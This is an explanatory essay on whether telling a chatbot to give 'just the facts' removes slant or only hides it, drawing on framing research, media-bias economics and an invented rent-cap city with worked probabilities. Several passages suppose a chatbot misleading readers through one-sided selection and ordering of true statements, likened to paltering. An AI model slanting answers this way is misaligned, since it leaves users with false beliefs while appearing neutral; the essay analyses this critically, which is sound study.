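# Does telling a language model to give "just the facts" make its answers neutral, or only hide the framing?

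## What a "just the facts" instruction asks for, and what it might do

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on these models, disputed questions such as whether a tax works, who started a war, or whether a city should limit rents. Many also ask for "just the facts", or for an objective summary without spin. Such a request is a *neutrality instruction*, meaning any text that tells a model to be neutral, objective or factual, or to drop framing. Neutrality instructions plainly change how answers sound, but it is harder to establish whether they also make the answers favour one side less.

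### How the instruction reaches the model

A language model continues the text it is given, one word or part of a word at a time. That text includes the user's message, called the *user prompt*, and usually a *system prompt* that comes before it. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that developed the model, or from the business or agency that operates it, and most users never see it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, describes system prompts as plain-language guidelines for responding to users' queries, and mentions that a customer can add a further layer of instructions to the developer's. A neutrality instruction can appear in any of these places.

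For a Washington Post test reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) used a system prompt that told each model to "Write no more than 30 words" at a ninth-grade reading level, without a title or the first person. None of these instructions concerns politics, but thirty words hold two or three facts at most, so the model has to select which facts to include and leave out almost everything else.

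A "just the facts" instruction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can change the whole answer and not only the adjectives. The model may give the same facts in cooler language, or it may give different facts. As Schaul explains, by the time the model receives the instruction, companies have already chosen the training text and paid workers to score which answers are better, and both choices can leave the model with a political lean.

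A reader may give the instruction because she wants to make up her own mind or suspects the chatbot of taking sides. Companies have to consider their customers, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) ties ChatGPT's value as a tool for learning to users' trust that it is objective. Governments also buy these systems. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, US agencies may buy only language models developed to be truthful and to serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Agencies must now write those principles into every new solicitation and order for a language model, according to the Department of Energy's purchasing guidance (2026).

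### What counts as framing

The most influential definition of framing in communication research comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Salience here means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Under this definition, the choice of facts can itself be part of the framing, which conflicts with the assumption behind a "just the facts" request that a careful writer can remove the framing and leave the facts.

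Selection comes first in that definition. A writer who reports four true facts about a policy and leaves out four others has framed the policy, even without using a loaded word, if the reported facts push the reader toward a verdict. Entman wrote that omissions may guide an audience as much as inclusions do, and gave the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War as an example. News reports presented two remedies for Iraq's aggression, war soon or sanctions now with war likely later, and gave different facts and evaluations for each. They left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because leading politicians had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. A reporter could get every sentence right and still leave the audience thinking there were only two options. Entman concluded that journalists may follow the rules of objective reporting and yet convey a dominant frame that keeps most people from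 a balanced assessment.

Checking each sentence separately may not reveal the framing either. According to Entman, many sentences in a framed text don't frame anything by themselves. The frame comes from which sentences appear together and which are left out.

Not every selection of facts is biased. A selection can promote the reading that the evidence is mixed, and sometimes that reading is right. But under the definition, an answer can consist entirely of facts and still be framed.

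Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as We Know it*, call this definition of framing too loose to have practical value. If a change in which facts a text contains counts as a change of frame, then almost any two texts differ in framing, and an experimenter who sees readers change their minds cannot tell whether the cause was the presentation or better arguments in one text. Cacciatore and colleagues would reserve the word "framing" for different presentations of the same information.

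That is a fair complaint about experiments on readers. It matters less when the worry is about slanted answers, because one-sided facts can mislead a reader even if the proper name for that is persuasion. But the complaint is a good reason to define terms separately. *Framing*, in the broad sense, is presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out and the reader leans toward a certain reading of it. *Wording* is the part of framing that comes from the choice of words, labels, tone and hedges. *Selection* is which true statements, sources and viewpoints an answer includes or leaves out. *Ordering* is what the answer puts first or last, and what it puts in a main or subordinate clause.

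An answer can be worded neutrally and still be biased in which facts it includes. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it scores its own models. It treats language that amplifies a user's political stance as one kind of bias and "asymmetric coverage", in which an answer dwells on one perspective or omits others, as another. It also accepts that an answer may be biased even when each fact in it is correct.

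Survey researchers have known for decades that order alone can change people's answers. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) describes a classic case. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in newspaper reporters from Communist countries to report the news as they saw it, 36% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether a country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to the original question, although its wording had not changed. Hearing the other question first had brought a norm of even-handedness to mind.

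*Slant* is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one side of a dispute, whether through wording, selection or ordering. The tendency must be systematic because a single lopsided answer may be an accident. *Perceived slant* is the political lean that human readers report seeing in an answer. It can differ from actual slant, because readers may miss a slant or see one that isn't there. A *neutral* answer is one without slant, but this definition is of little use without a standard for treating the sides evenly, and people disagree about that standard.

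### What deleting words can remove

Researchers distinguish two kinds of frames. An *equivalence frame* states the same fact in different but logically equivalent words, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment. An *emphasis frame* emphasizes some considerations over others, so two versions no longer carry the same information. The difference matters because "drop the framing" asks the model to delete something, and deletion affects the two kinds differently.

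Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known equivalence frame in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

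Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option and 78% the gamble. Saving 200 of 600 people means losing the other 400, so the programmes were unchanged, but support for the certain one was 50 percentage points lower than in the first group. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people weigh outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains, such as lives saved, and to accept it when they think about losses, such as deaths.

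The result has been replicated, though the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. Druckman repeated the disease problem with his own students and found that 68% chose the safe option when outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 24% when they were described as deaths. When he labelled the safe option as the policy of the respondent's own political party and the gamble as the other party's, the gap shrank from 44 points to 15 (74% against 59%). He also notes that the disease problem produces one of the strongest framing effects on record, so we shouldn't expect an ordinary change of wording to move readers by fifty points.

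The sentence "200 people will be saved" has no adjective, opinion or hedge for a "just the facts" instruction to remove. The frame is in the word "saved", and cutting that word would also cut the fact. Removing the frame requires adding information, as in "Of 600 people, 200 will live and 400 will die." This version is more neutral but longer, while the instruction seems to ask for something shorter.

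Swapping one word for another does not reliably remove framing either. Druckman reports that in surveys from the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it, and it is hard to say which wording is the plain one. Even when two phrasings are logically equivalent, a reader may take the choice between them as a hint of the writer's opinion. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third do not. A speaker who mentions the two-thirds gives some sign of being in favour. An established label can also be a frame, but a writer who avoids a term like "affirmative action" once it is in general use risks losing credibility or confusing the audience, a point Entman takes from the sociologist William Gamson.

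Words like "disastrous", "finally" or "so-called" can usually be deleted without losing a fact, and a model that follows a "just the facts" instruction can be expected to drop them. This helps, but such words are only part of how wording frames an answer.

The standard illustration of emphasis frames is an experiment on television news. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed each participant one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who watched the other. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, replicated the findings. The stories did not differ in how readily they brought free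 speech or public order to mind. They seem to have affected tolerance by changing how important participants thought public order was.

These viewers did not make the mistake that the students made with the disease. Free speech and public order are different considerations that both bear on whether a rally should go ahead, so somebody who changes her mind after hearing more about one of them may be reasoning well. Druckman stresses this difference between the two cases. Whether the emphasis or the information that comes with it changes people's minds is a separate question for experiments. But a viewer who has seen only one story, however well she reasons, cannot know what the other would have added.

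An editor could perhaps have deleted part of the frame from the Klan stories. Both stories mentioned several considerations and emphasised one, according to *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001). If some of that emphasis comes from a headline or a closing line about what is really at stake, cutting the line reduces it. But if a story is slanted because it never mentions public order, cutting can't supply the missing point. Cutting can even make the slant worse if the editor treats the one sentence from the other side as padding.

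Emphasis frames are the harder kind to deal with, and they are also common. Brugman observes that politicians and journalists regularly highlight some aspects of an issue over others to convey where they stand. About nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames.

### A rent cap in an invented city

Suppose that Port Ellery, an imaginary city, limits yearly rent rises in its older buildings. Five years later, researchers have established eight facts about the cap's effects, four in its favour and four against. All eight are equally well supported and matter equally to whether the cap did more good than harm.

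| Favourable to the cap | Unfavourable to the cap |
|---|---|
| Yearly rent rises for sitting tenants fell from 6% to 2%. | Owners withdrew 8% of capped flats from the rental market. |
| Evictions fell by 15%. | Permits for new rental housing fell by 12%. |
| The share of tenants who spend over half their income on rent fell from 28% to 23%. | Rents in uncapped flats rose 9% more than in neighbouring cities. |
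| Mid-year school moves among tenants' children fell by 10%. | Spending on repairs in capped buildings fell by 20%. |

The equal weights are a stipulation, since real evidence is never this tidy. They provide a standard that real disputes lack, because anyone who knew all eight findings would have to conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced.

A user asks a chatbot how the cap has worked out, and gets this:

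> The rent cap has been a lifeline for Port Ellery's hard-pressed tenants. It finally tamed runaway rents, cutting yearly rises for sitting tenants from a brutal 6% to just 2%. Evictions plunged by 15%. The share of tenants forced to hand over more than half their income tumbled from 28% to 23%, and disruptive mid-year school moves among their children dropped by 10%.

The user asks again, for just the facts:

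> After Port Ellery introduced the rent cap, annual rent increases for existing tenants fell from 6% to 2%. Evictions fell by 15%. The share of tenants who spend more than half their income on rent fell from 28% to 23%. Mid-year school moves among tenants' children fell by 10%.

The second answer drops "lifeline" and "runaway rents", and every sentence in it would pass a fact-check. But like the first, it includes the four favourable findings and none of the unfavourable ones. A reader who took it for a fair sample of the evidence would conclude that the cap had been a success, and a short probability calculation can show how wrong she would be. She would also have less warning of the slant, because the second answer has no word like "lifeline" to show a wary reader which side it favours and lead her to discount what follows.

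An answer that includes both sides can still favour one through how it arranges them. "Evictions fell by 15%, although permits for new rental housing fell by 12%" and "Permits for new rental housing fell by 12%, although evictions fell by 15%" contain the same two findings, one from each column. Readers take the main clause as the point and the "although" clause as a concession, so a model that always put the tenants' gains in the main clause would favour the cap even if it mentioned every drawback.

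### Reduction, relocation and concealment

Suppose now that the chatbot's usual answer is a little less extreme. It presents four findings, three favourable to the cap and one unfavourable, in loaded language. Somebody then adds a neutrality instruction. The instruction might have no effect, or it might push the answers to the opposite side. Apart from those cases, there are three hypotheses. Under *reduction*, slant falls overall. Under *relocation*, slant moves out of wording and into selection and ordering. Under *concealment*, slant stays as it was and readers notice it less. For Port Ellery, the three hypotheses predict the following.

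| | Wording | Selection | Ordering | Readers' beliefs about the cap | Perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Loaded words go | Evens out, say to two findings each way | Neither side regularly gets the better place | Move closer to an even verdict | Falls |
| Relocation | Loaded words go | Grows more lopsided, say to four against none | May also tilt further, with costs in a closing "although" clause | Stay about as favourable as before | Probably falls |
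| Concealment | Loaded words go | Stays at three against one | Stays as it was | Stay as favourable as before | Falls |

All three hypotheses predict flatter wording, and all three are compatible with readers perceiving less slant. So a researcher who counts loaded words, or asks readers whether an answer seems biased, may find a large improvement and still not know which hypothesis is true. To tell them apart, the researcher has to count the findings on each side and note where they appear in the answer.

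Analyzing the text of the answers can't show whether the instruction reduced the framing's effect or only hid the framing. The two sample answers about Port Ellery select the same facts and put them in the same order, which looks like concealment. But if words like "lifeline" and "brutal" had been pushing readers toward the cap, removing them partly reduced the framing's effect. If the words did little except show which side the answer was on, removing them improved nothing and deprived the reader of a warning. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to measure what readers believe about the cap after reading one answer or the other.

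The flat answer may even mislead more than the loaded one. Druckman ran two experiments on whether a frame's effect depends on who offers it. In one, he attributed the same statements about aid to the poor to either the former general Colin Powell, whom participants in a pretest had rated most credible, or the talk-show host Jerry Springer, whom they had rated least credible. His results suggest that a frame needs a credible source to influence people. If flat prose makes a chatbot seem more credible, a one-sided selection of facts could persuade more readers with the instruction than without it. This is conjecture, because Druckman's sources were well-known people and he did not vary the tone of the statements.

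The effect may also vary by model and topic. The same instruction might make a model's answers on rents more neutral but only make the framing of its answers on immigration less obvious, and an average over the two topics would not accurately describe either.

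## How a list of true statements can slant an answer

Suppose a reader believes all four sentences of the flat answer about Port Ellery, the imaginary city with the rent cap. The sentences are true and she reasons correctly from them, but her conclusion is still far from the one she would have reached with the full evidence. We can calculate how far with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in.

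### The rent cap in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

> odds after a finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding if the cap helped ÷ chance of the finding if it did not)

"Helped" here means the cap did more good than harm. The fraction in brackets, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly a finding supports one answer over the other. Suppose the reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each favourable finding is twice as likely to turn up if the cap helped than if it didn't, so it doubles her odds. Each unfavourable finding halves them. The factor of two is invented, but the strengths are equal because all eight findings were stipulated to matter equally.

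| What the reader learns | Odds that the cap helped | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All eight findings | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two favourable, two unfavourable | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three favourable, one unfavourable | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Four favourable | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The first two findings of a balanced list, both favourable, after which she stops reading | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The flat answer therefore takes her to 94% when the evidence supports 50%. An answer with three favourable findings and one unfavourable one looks fairer because it mentions a drawback, but it still takes her to 80%. The last row has the same result even though its list is complete, because the error there comes from the order of the findings and how far the reader gets.

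Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent given whether the cap helped. Someone who already knew whether it helped would then learn nothing about one finding from hearing another. Real findings about a single policy often fail this condition. In Port Ellery, slower rent rises would by themselves reduce the share of tenants who spend over half their income on rent, so a reader who knows about the rents should give less weight to the second figure. If that figure multiplied her odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the four favourable findings would give 9.6 to 1, or 91%. An answer can therefore also slant by repetition. Three sentences about one underlying gain look like three pieces of evidence, and a reader who counts them that way becomes too confident.

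The same arithmetic gives a measure of selection, the *balance score*, which is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the likelihood ratios of the findings an answer includes. Each favourable finding in Port Ellery adds 1 and each unfavourable one subtracts 1, so the score is the net number of times the answer doubles the reader's odds. The four-sentence answer scores +4, the three-to-one answer +2 and the full list 0. When findings overlap, each ratio must be calculated given the findings already counted.

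Zero is the right score in Port Ellery only because its eight findings cancel out. A second city might have six favourable findings and two unfavourable ones, for a total of +4. There, an answer with two findings from each side would score zero but be slanted against the cap, because it would leave the reader at 50% when the full evidence would take her to 94%. An answer's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of the pool of findings it was drawn from. For short answers, comparing averages per finding is fairer, since four findings can't carry as much weight as eight. By that measure, an answer with three favourable findings and one unfavourable one would represent the second city exactly, at +0.5 per finding.

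To calculate a score, somebody has to list the findings the answer could have included and decide how much each one counts. That is hard in a real dispute, and it is unclear whether anyone can do it without relying on values.

### Distortion and filtering

Economists have long modelled omission, mostly in newspapers. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone survey this work in *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (2014) and define bias as a property of a *reporting strategy*, the rule an outlet uses to turn the facts it has gathered into a report. Loosely, strategy A is biased to the right of strategy B if a reader who expected B would tend to shift their views to the right when the outlet switched to A without telling them. The definition only compares strategies, so it doesn't require a neutral point.

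They then divide bias into two kinds. In *distortion*, the outlet could have reported what it knew but did not. This includes false statements and needless omissions, as when an outlet learns of a scandal in the party it favours and publishes nothing. In *filtering*, the facts don't all fit in the report, so the outlet has to select a few or summarize many.

Their example is a 2003 battle between American troops and Iraqi fighters in the city of Samarra. In the opening paragraphs of three outlets' reports, only Fox News mentioned that US forces had captured eight Iraqis, only the New York Times mentioned Iraqis' anger, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the bodies of civilians at the local hospital. Fox put the number of Iraqis killed at "at least 54", and the Times at "as many as 54". All three paragraphs could pass a fact-check, though they leave very different impressions of the battle.

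An omission is distortion if the answer had room for the missing fact, and filtering if it didn't. A chatbot with unlimited space distorts its answer if it leaves out the fall in building permits. Under the thirty-word limit of the Washington Post's test, the same omission is filtering, because the answer had to leave something out. When a "just the facts" instruction also shortens answers, some omissions are unavoidable, which makes any particular one harder to object to.

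Gentzkow and colleagues point out that a truthful report is at least as useful as a distorted one to any reader, whatever she has to decide, but two reports that select different true facts usually can't be ranked this way. A tenant about to rent a rent-capped flat most needs the figures on rents and evictions, while a builder most needs the figure on permits. They conclude that a "centrist" rule for selecting facts has no special status.

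I would not carry that conclusion over to chatbots unchanged.

A one-sided list of facts can be useful to a reader who has a particular decision to make and knows which facts the source tends to pick. But a reader who asks whether the cap worked wants to judge it overall. If she takes the answer at face value, two findings from each side will leave her closer to the truth than four from one side.

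The best-known model of why outlets omit facts is in *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005). The paper takes the word "slanting" from the linguist S. I. Hayakawa, who used it to mean selecting favourable or unfavourable details, and illustrates it with a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One imaginary newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are unemployed, bringing the rate to 6.3%, and quotes an economist who blames the government. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percent, and quotes a strategist who recommends buying stocks. Neither story contains a false statement, but the first omits the earlier rate of 6.1% and the second omits the current rate of 6.3%.

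In the model, a newspaper receives some data *d* and publishes *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. Readers dislike slant, but they also dislike news that conflicts with what they already believe, *b*. Both dislikes grow with the square of the distance. If *c* is the weight on slant and *f* the weight on conflict, the slant that pleases a reader most is

> *s* = *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*) × (*b* − *d*)

With equal weights, the published story is halfway between the data and the reader's belief. Competition doesn't remove this slant. When all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. When readers are divided, two newspapers move apart to avoid a price war, and each slants toward a point 1.5 times as extreme as the beliefs of its most extreme readers.

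Mullainathan and Shleifer also model how slanting works, and their model closely fits Port Ellery. In it, the facts are a string of positive and negative items, and a newspaper slants upward by leaving out negative ones. Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover the whole string, because each prints what the other leaves out. If both slant the same way, she learns only what the less slanted one prints. By the same reasoning, asking a second chatbot helps little if it leans the same way as the first. Even a chatbot with the opposite slant helps less when answers are short, because the reader can recover all the facts only if each chatbot includes every item on its own side.

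*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents a model in which outlets slant their reports toward their customers' prior beliefs to build a reputation for quality. This happens even if readers don't enjoy agreement, because a reader who can't check a report treats its agreement with what she already thinks as a sign that the source is good. The model predicts less bias where people receive independent evidence of what is true.

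### Selection measured in the news

Models of omission are hard to test because a researcher can read what an outlet published but usually can't see what it left out. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes a case where Tim Groeling, a political scientist at UCLA, could see both. ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News all ran their own polls on presidential approval, and Groeling compared those polls with the ones they reported on their evening news programmes between January 1997 and February 2008.

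CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33% more likely to report the drop for George W. Bush. ABC and NBC leaned the same way, though the three networks' results varied in statistical significance. Fox's *Special Report* leaned the other way. In the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three statistical models, it was 67% less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton, and 36% more likely to report a rise than a fall for Bush.

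If Clinton's approval had risen and fallen equally often, a CBS viewer would have heard about roughly 65 drops for every 100 rises, and each figure would have been correct. Groeling's design is strong because the pool of polls is complete and each poll has an obvious direction, but it doesn't show why the editors chose as they did. Groeling says that any judgment of lopsided coverage must take into account the context of news making, including professional ideas of what is newsworthy.

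In *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010) compared the number of articles about unemployment in about 140 American newspapers from 1996 to 2005 with the official unemployment rate. They classified each newspaper by how often it endorsed Democratic or Republican candidates. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, newspapers that strongly tended to endorse Republicans published about 10% fewer articles about it per month under Bush than under Clinton, while those that strongly tended to endorse Democrats published about 7% more.

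These shifts are modest, and they show only how newspapers differ from one another, since nobody knows how many articles a newspaper should run at a given unemployment rate. The pattern also varied by subject. Coverage of the budget deficit followed the politics of a newspaper's readers more than its endorsements, and coverage of inflation showed no partisan pattern. Still, the study found slant by counting articles with a keyword search, without looking at tone. A researcher who examined only the wording of the articles would have missed it.

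Larcinese and colleagues argue that suppressing news may matter more than the tone of coverage, because a reader who sees no story about unemployment can't easily tell whether nothing happened or the newspaper chose not to report it.

### What a reader can infer from silence

A suspicious reader can sometimes work out what is missing. The classic argument, in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), involves a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer knows he earns more when she buys more, and she can tell when he is holding something back.

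In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He can always disclose everything, so he will give a partial report only if it makes her think at least as well of the product as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands his habits can't overrate the product on average. If partial reports never lower her opinion and can't raise it on average, they leave it the same as full disclosure would. She assumes that whatever he withholds is bad, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

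Suppose a chatbot favours the cap, and the reader knows that eight findings exist, that the chatbot had room for all of them, and that it reports every favourable one. When she sees four, she concludes that the other four are unfavourable and stays at 50%, so the one-sided answer doesn't mislead her.

Limited space weakens this defence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst he reported. In Port Ellery, a reader who knows that the chatbot has room for only four findings and picks the most favourable learns only that at least four of the eight were favourable. If a favourable finding doubles the odds and an unfavourable one halves them, each finding has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the cap helped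 and a one-third chance if it didn't. The chance of at least four favourable findings is then 91% if the cap helped and 26% if it didn't, which gives odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% probability that it helped. That is better than 94%, but she still can't work out how many drawbacks there were.

The table shows how much the reader's conclusion depends on what she assumes about the source. In every row, she has read the same four favourable findings and knows that eight findings exist.

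| What the reader assumes about the chatbot | Odds that the cap helped | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It picks findings without regard to side | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| It probably does so, but there is a one-in-five chance that it picks the four most favourable | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| It picks the four most favourable and has room for only four | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| It reports every favourable finding and leaves out the rest | 1 to 1 | 50% |

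Even slight suspicion can change a reader's belief a lot when an answer gives four findings on one side and none on the other, because such an answer is much more likely to come from a slanted source. An answer that includes a token drawback gives her less reason for suspicion. Loaded words could also make her more suspicious, so an instruction to be neutral that removes them could make her belief less accurate.

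Milgrom's argument fails for a reader who thinks the source has no motive, since she has no reason to assume that the facts it left out are unfavorable. A reader can easily believe that a chatbot has no motive, because it earns nothing from rent caps and the user has just told it to be neutral. But the training text or the people who rated answers can slant a chatbot's answer even if it has no motive, and a reader who asks what the chatbot stands to gain will overlook both.

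Experiments suggest that people make too little allowance for withheld information, even in simpler settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because they seldom learn which findings an answer left out.

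### What a bare fact implies

Everyday conversation gives readers a reason to draw the opposite conclusion from silence. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners understand more than a sentence literally states because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. He thought cooperative speakers follow several maxims, including quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires) and relation (be relevant). An *implicature* is what a listener infers from these assumptions. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, though the teacher never states it.

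The omission in that example is obvious because everyone knows what a reference should contain, but a reader who asks how a rent cap has worked out doesn't know what the answer should include. If she gets four favourable findings, Grice's maxim of quantity gives her reason to think there are no unfavourable ones of similar importance, since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned them. She would take the silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does, if she thought the source was trying to sell her something, but asking for "just the facts" encourages her to think it is trying to help.

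The reader expects the facts to be relevant, which also affects how she reads the ones that are included. The flat answer begins, "After Port Ellery introduced the rent cap, annual rent increases for existing tenants fell." "After" gives only the sequence, but she will assume that the cap caused the fall, because otherwise there would be little point in mentioning the cap. She is right about Port Ellery, but if researchers in a real city had found the fall and not its cause, the same sentence would be true and still suggest a cause that nobody had established.

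In 2006 the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie used the name *information leakage* for the hints that speakers can give by choosing one of several equivalent descriptions. In one of their experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and the experimenters then asked them for either the "half-empty" or the "half-full" cup. Both cups held the same amount, but participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for the half-empty one. A listener could therefore get a hint from the description about whether the cup had started full or empty.

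In the same way, a reader who is told that owners withdrew 8% of capped flats, rather than that 92% stayed on the market, may conclude that 8% is a lot. That inference might be useful if a human expert chose the wording. But a language model may use the wording because it is common in its training text, and then the inference rests on what other people thought about other cities.

*Paltering* means misleading people with true statements. Todd Rogers and colleagues studied it in two pilot studies and six experiments, published in 2017 and mostly about negotiation. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive, because a palterer actively offers true statements that create a false impression. For example, a seller asked about a car's engine trouble might reply that the car started without difficulty last week. Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common and that many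 negotiators preferred it to outright lying. Palterers tended to defend themselves by pointing out that their statements were true, whereas the people they misled focused on the false impression and judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

Paltering means deliberately misleading someone with true statements, so whether a chatbot can palter depends on whether it has intentions. Either way, true statements can leave a reader who asked a direct question with a false belief. A fact-check applies the palterer's standard, because it tests each statement but not the impression they create together.

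### What order adds

The order of a list can slant an answer only because actual readers stop early, let one finding affect how they read the next, or treat position as a sign of importance. Someone who reads all eight findings and weighs each one properly ends at 50%, because multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order.

A list of four favourable and four unfavourable findings has a balance score of zero for a reader who finishes it. If one in five of the remaining readers stops after each finding, the average score depends on the order, because each finding counts only for the readers who reach it. With all four favourable findings first, the average is about +1.7, not far below the +2 of an answer with three favourable findings and one unfavourable one. If the same findings alternate, starting with a favourable one, the average is about +0.5.

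Early items can also change how people understand later ones. In a 1946 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch read out six traits of an imaginary person, from "intelligent" and "industrious" to "stubborn" and "envious", and gave other participants the same traits in reverse. Those who heard the good traits first formed a better impression. But Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn concluded in a 1992 review and model of such effects that the latest evidence often counts for more when people revise their opinion after each item. A chatbot's reader might give more weight to either the early or the late items, so we can't tell from theory alone which position in an answer favours a side.

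The choice of conjunction within a sentence also matters. A clause that begins with "although", or with "while" in the same sense, reads as the concession whether it comes first or second. With "but", the concession is the clause that comes first. The linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot analysed "A but B" as presenting two opposing arguments and giving more weight to B. "Evictions fell by 15%, but spending on repairs fell by 20%" therefore slants against the cap, and swapping the two halves slants the sentence in its favour.

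The balance score is zero for both versions, so ordering has to be measured separately. A researcher can record, over many answers, which side comes first and which side gets the main clause or the place after "but". A single sentence almost has to favour one side, since one finding must come before the other. If each side gets the better place about half the time, ordering does not slant the answers overall, even though each reader sees only one answer.

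## The argument that no selection of facts is free of values

The balance scores for Port Ellery relied on a stipulated list of findings and stipulated weights. In a real dispute somebody has to supply both, and a well-known philosophical argument concludes that nobody can do so without relying on values. If that is right, a user who asks a chatbot for "just the facts" is asking for something she can't have. The argument goes like this:

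1. Any finite answer leaves out true statements.
2. Leaving some out and keeping others requires a standard of relevance.
3. Standards of relevance depend on interests or values.
4. So no answer is free of values.
5. So no model can fully obey an instruction to drop framing.

This argument is mostly right, but people often think it proves more than it does. An answer can depend on values without taking a side, and telling a model to give "just the facts" may still do some good even if no model can fully obey.

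### What every answer leaves out

The classic defence of the premises is *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), by Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology. He argued that no description of reality can be complete, because even a single act of exchange has more aspects than anyone could describe and an endless number of causes. A full account of one lease in Port Ellery would have to cover the pen, the weather and the childhoods of both parties. He wrote of an event's causes that "there is nothing in the things themselves to set some of them apart" as deserving attention.

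It is hard to deny that every answer leaves something out, but omission is harmless by itself. If someone asks what year the cap began, an answer that gives only the year omits countless other facts without misleading them.

A writer can leave things out without a standard of relevance, by choosing at random. If a program randomly drew four of the eight Port Ellery findings, about 51% of its answers would contain two findings from each side, 46% would split three to one, and 3% would have all four on one side. The lopsided answers would favour the cap as often as they counted against it, so the program would have no slant, but it also wouldn't select findings by how much they matter.

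But the lottery needs no standard of relevance only because the people who wrote the list of eight had already applied one. They left out the colour of the front doors, and they decided what counts as one finding. Suppose the researchers had reported each favourable result twice, once for families and once for people living alone. The list would have eight favourable entries and four unfavourable ones, and a random answer would contain 2.7 favourable findings on average instead of two, although nothing in the city had changed.

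A language model can also omit a fact even if no one judged it irrelevant. If articles about rent control seldom mention repairs, a model trained on them may seldom mention repairs either. The premise about standards is therefore false as a description of how omissions happen, but it is true of how anyone could defend one, which is all the argument needs. Weber allowed for selection by a viewpoint that the writer holds "consciously or unconsciously". Unconscious selection is harder for a user to challenge, because the omission reflects the priorities of many writers, none of whom was answering her question.

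### Where a standard of relevance comes from

Weber argued that general laws cannot show which facts matter independently of anyone's interests. He was responding to a popular view that the essential part of reality is whatever falls under such laws. He thought these laws would help social scientists as a textbook of organic chemistry helps biologists. They might help explain how exchange for money came to dominate modern life, but not why that deserves an explanation more than anything else does.

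A simpler rule for a chatbot would be to report the largest effects. In Port Ellery, yearly rent rises for sitting tenants fell from 6% to 2%, a fall of two thirds, or four percentage points. This is the largest of the eight effects by the first measure and the smallest by the second. Even if all the effects were measured in the same unit, the rule would treat a 10% change in school moves as equal to a 10% change in building permits. Someone has to decide whether the two are equally important, because that can't be worked out from the figures.

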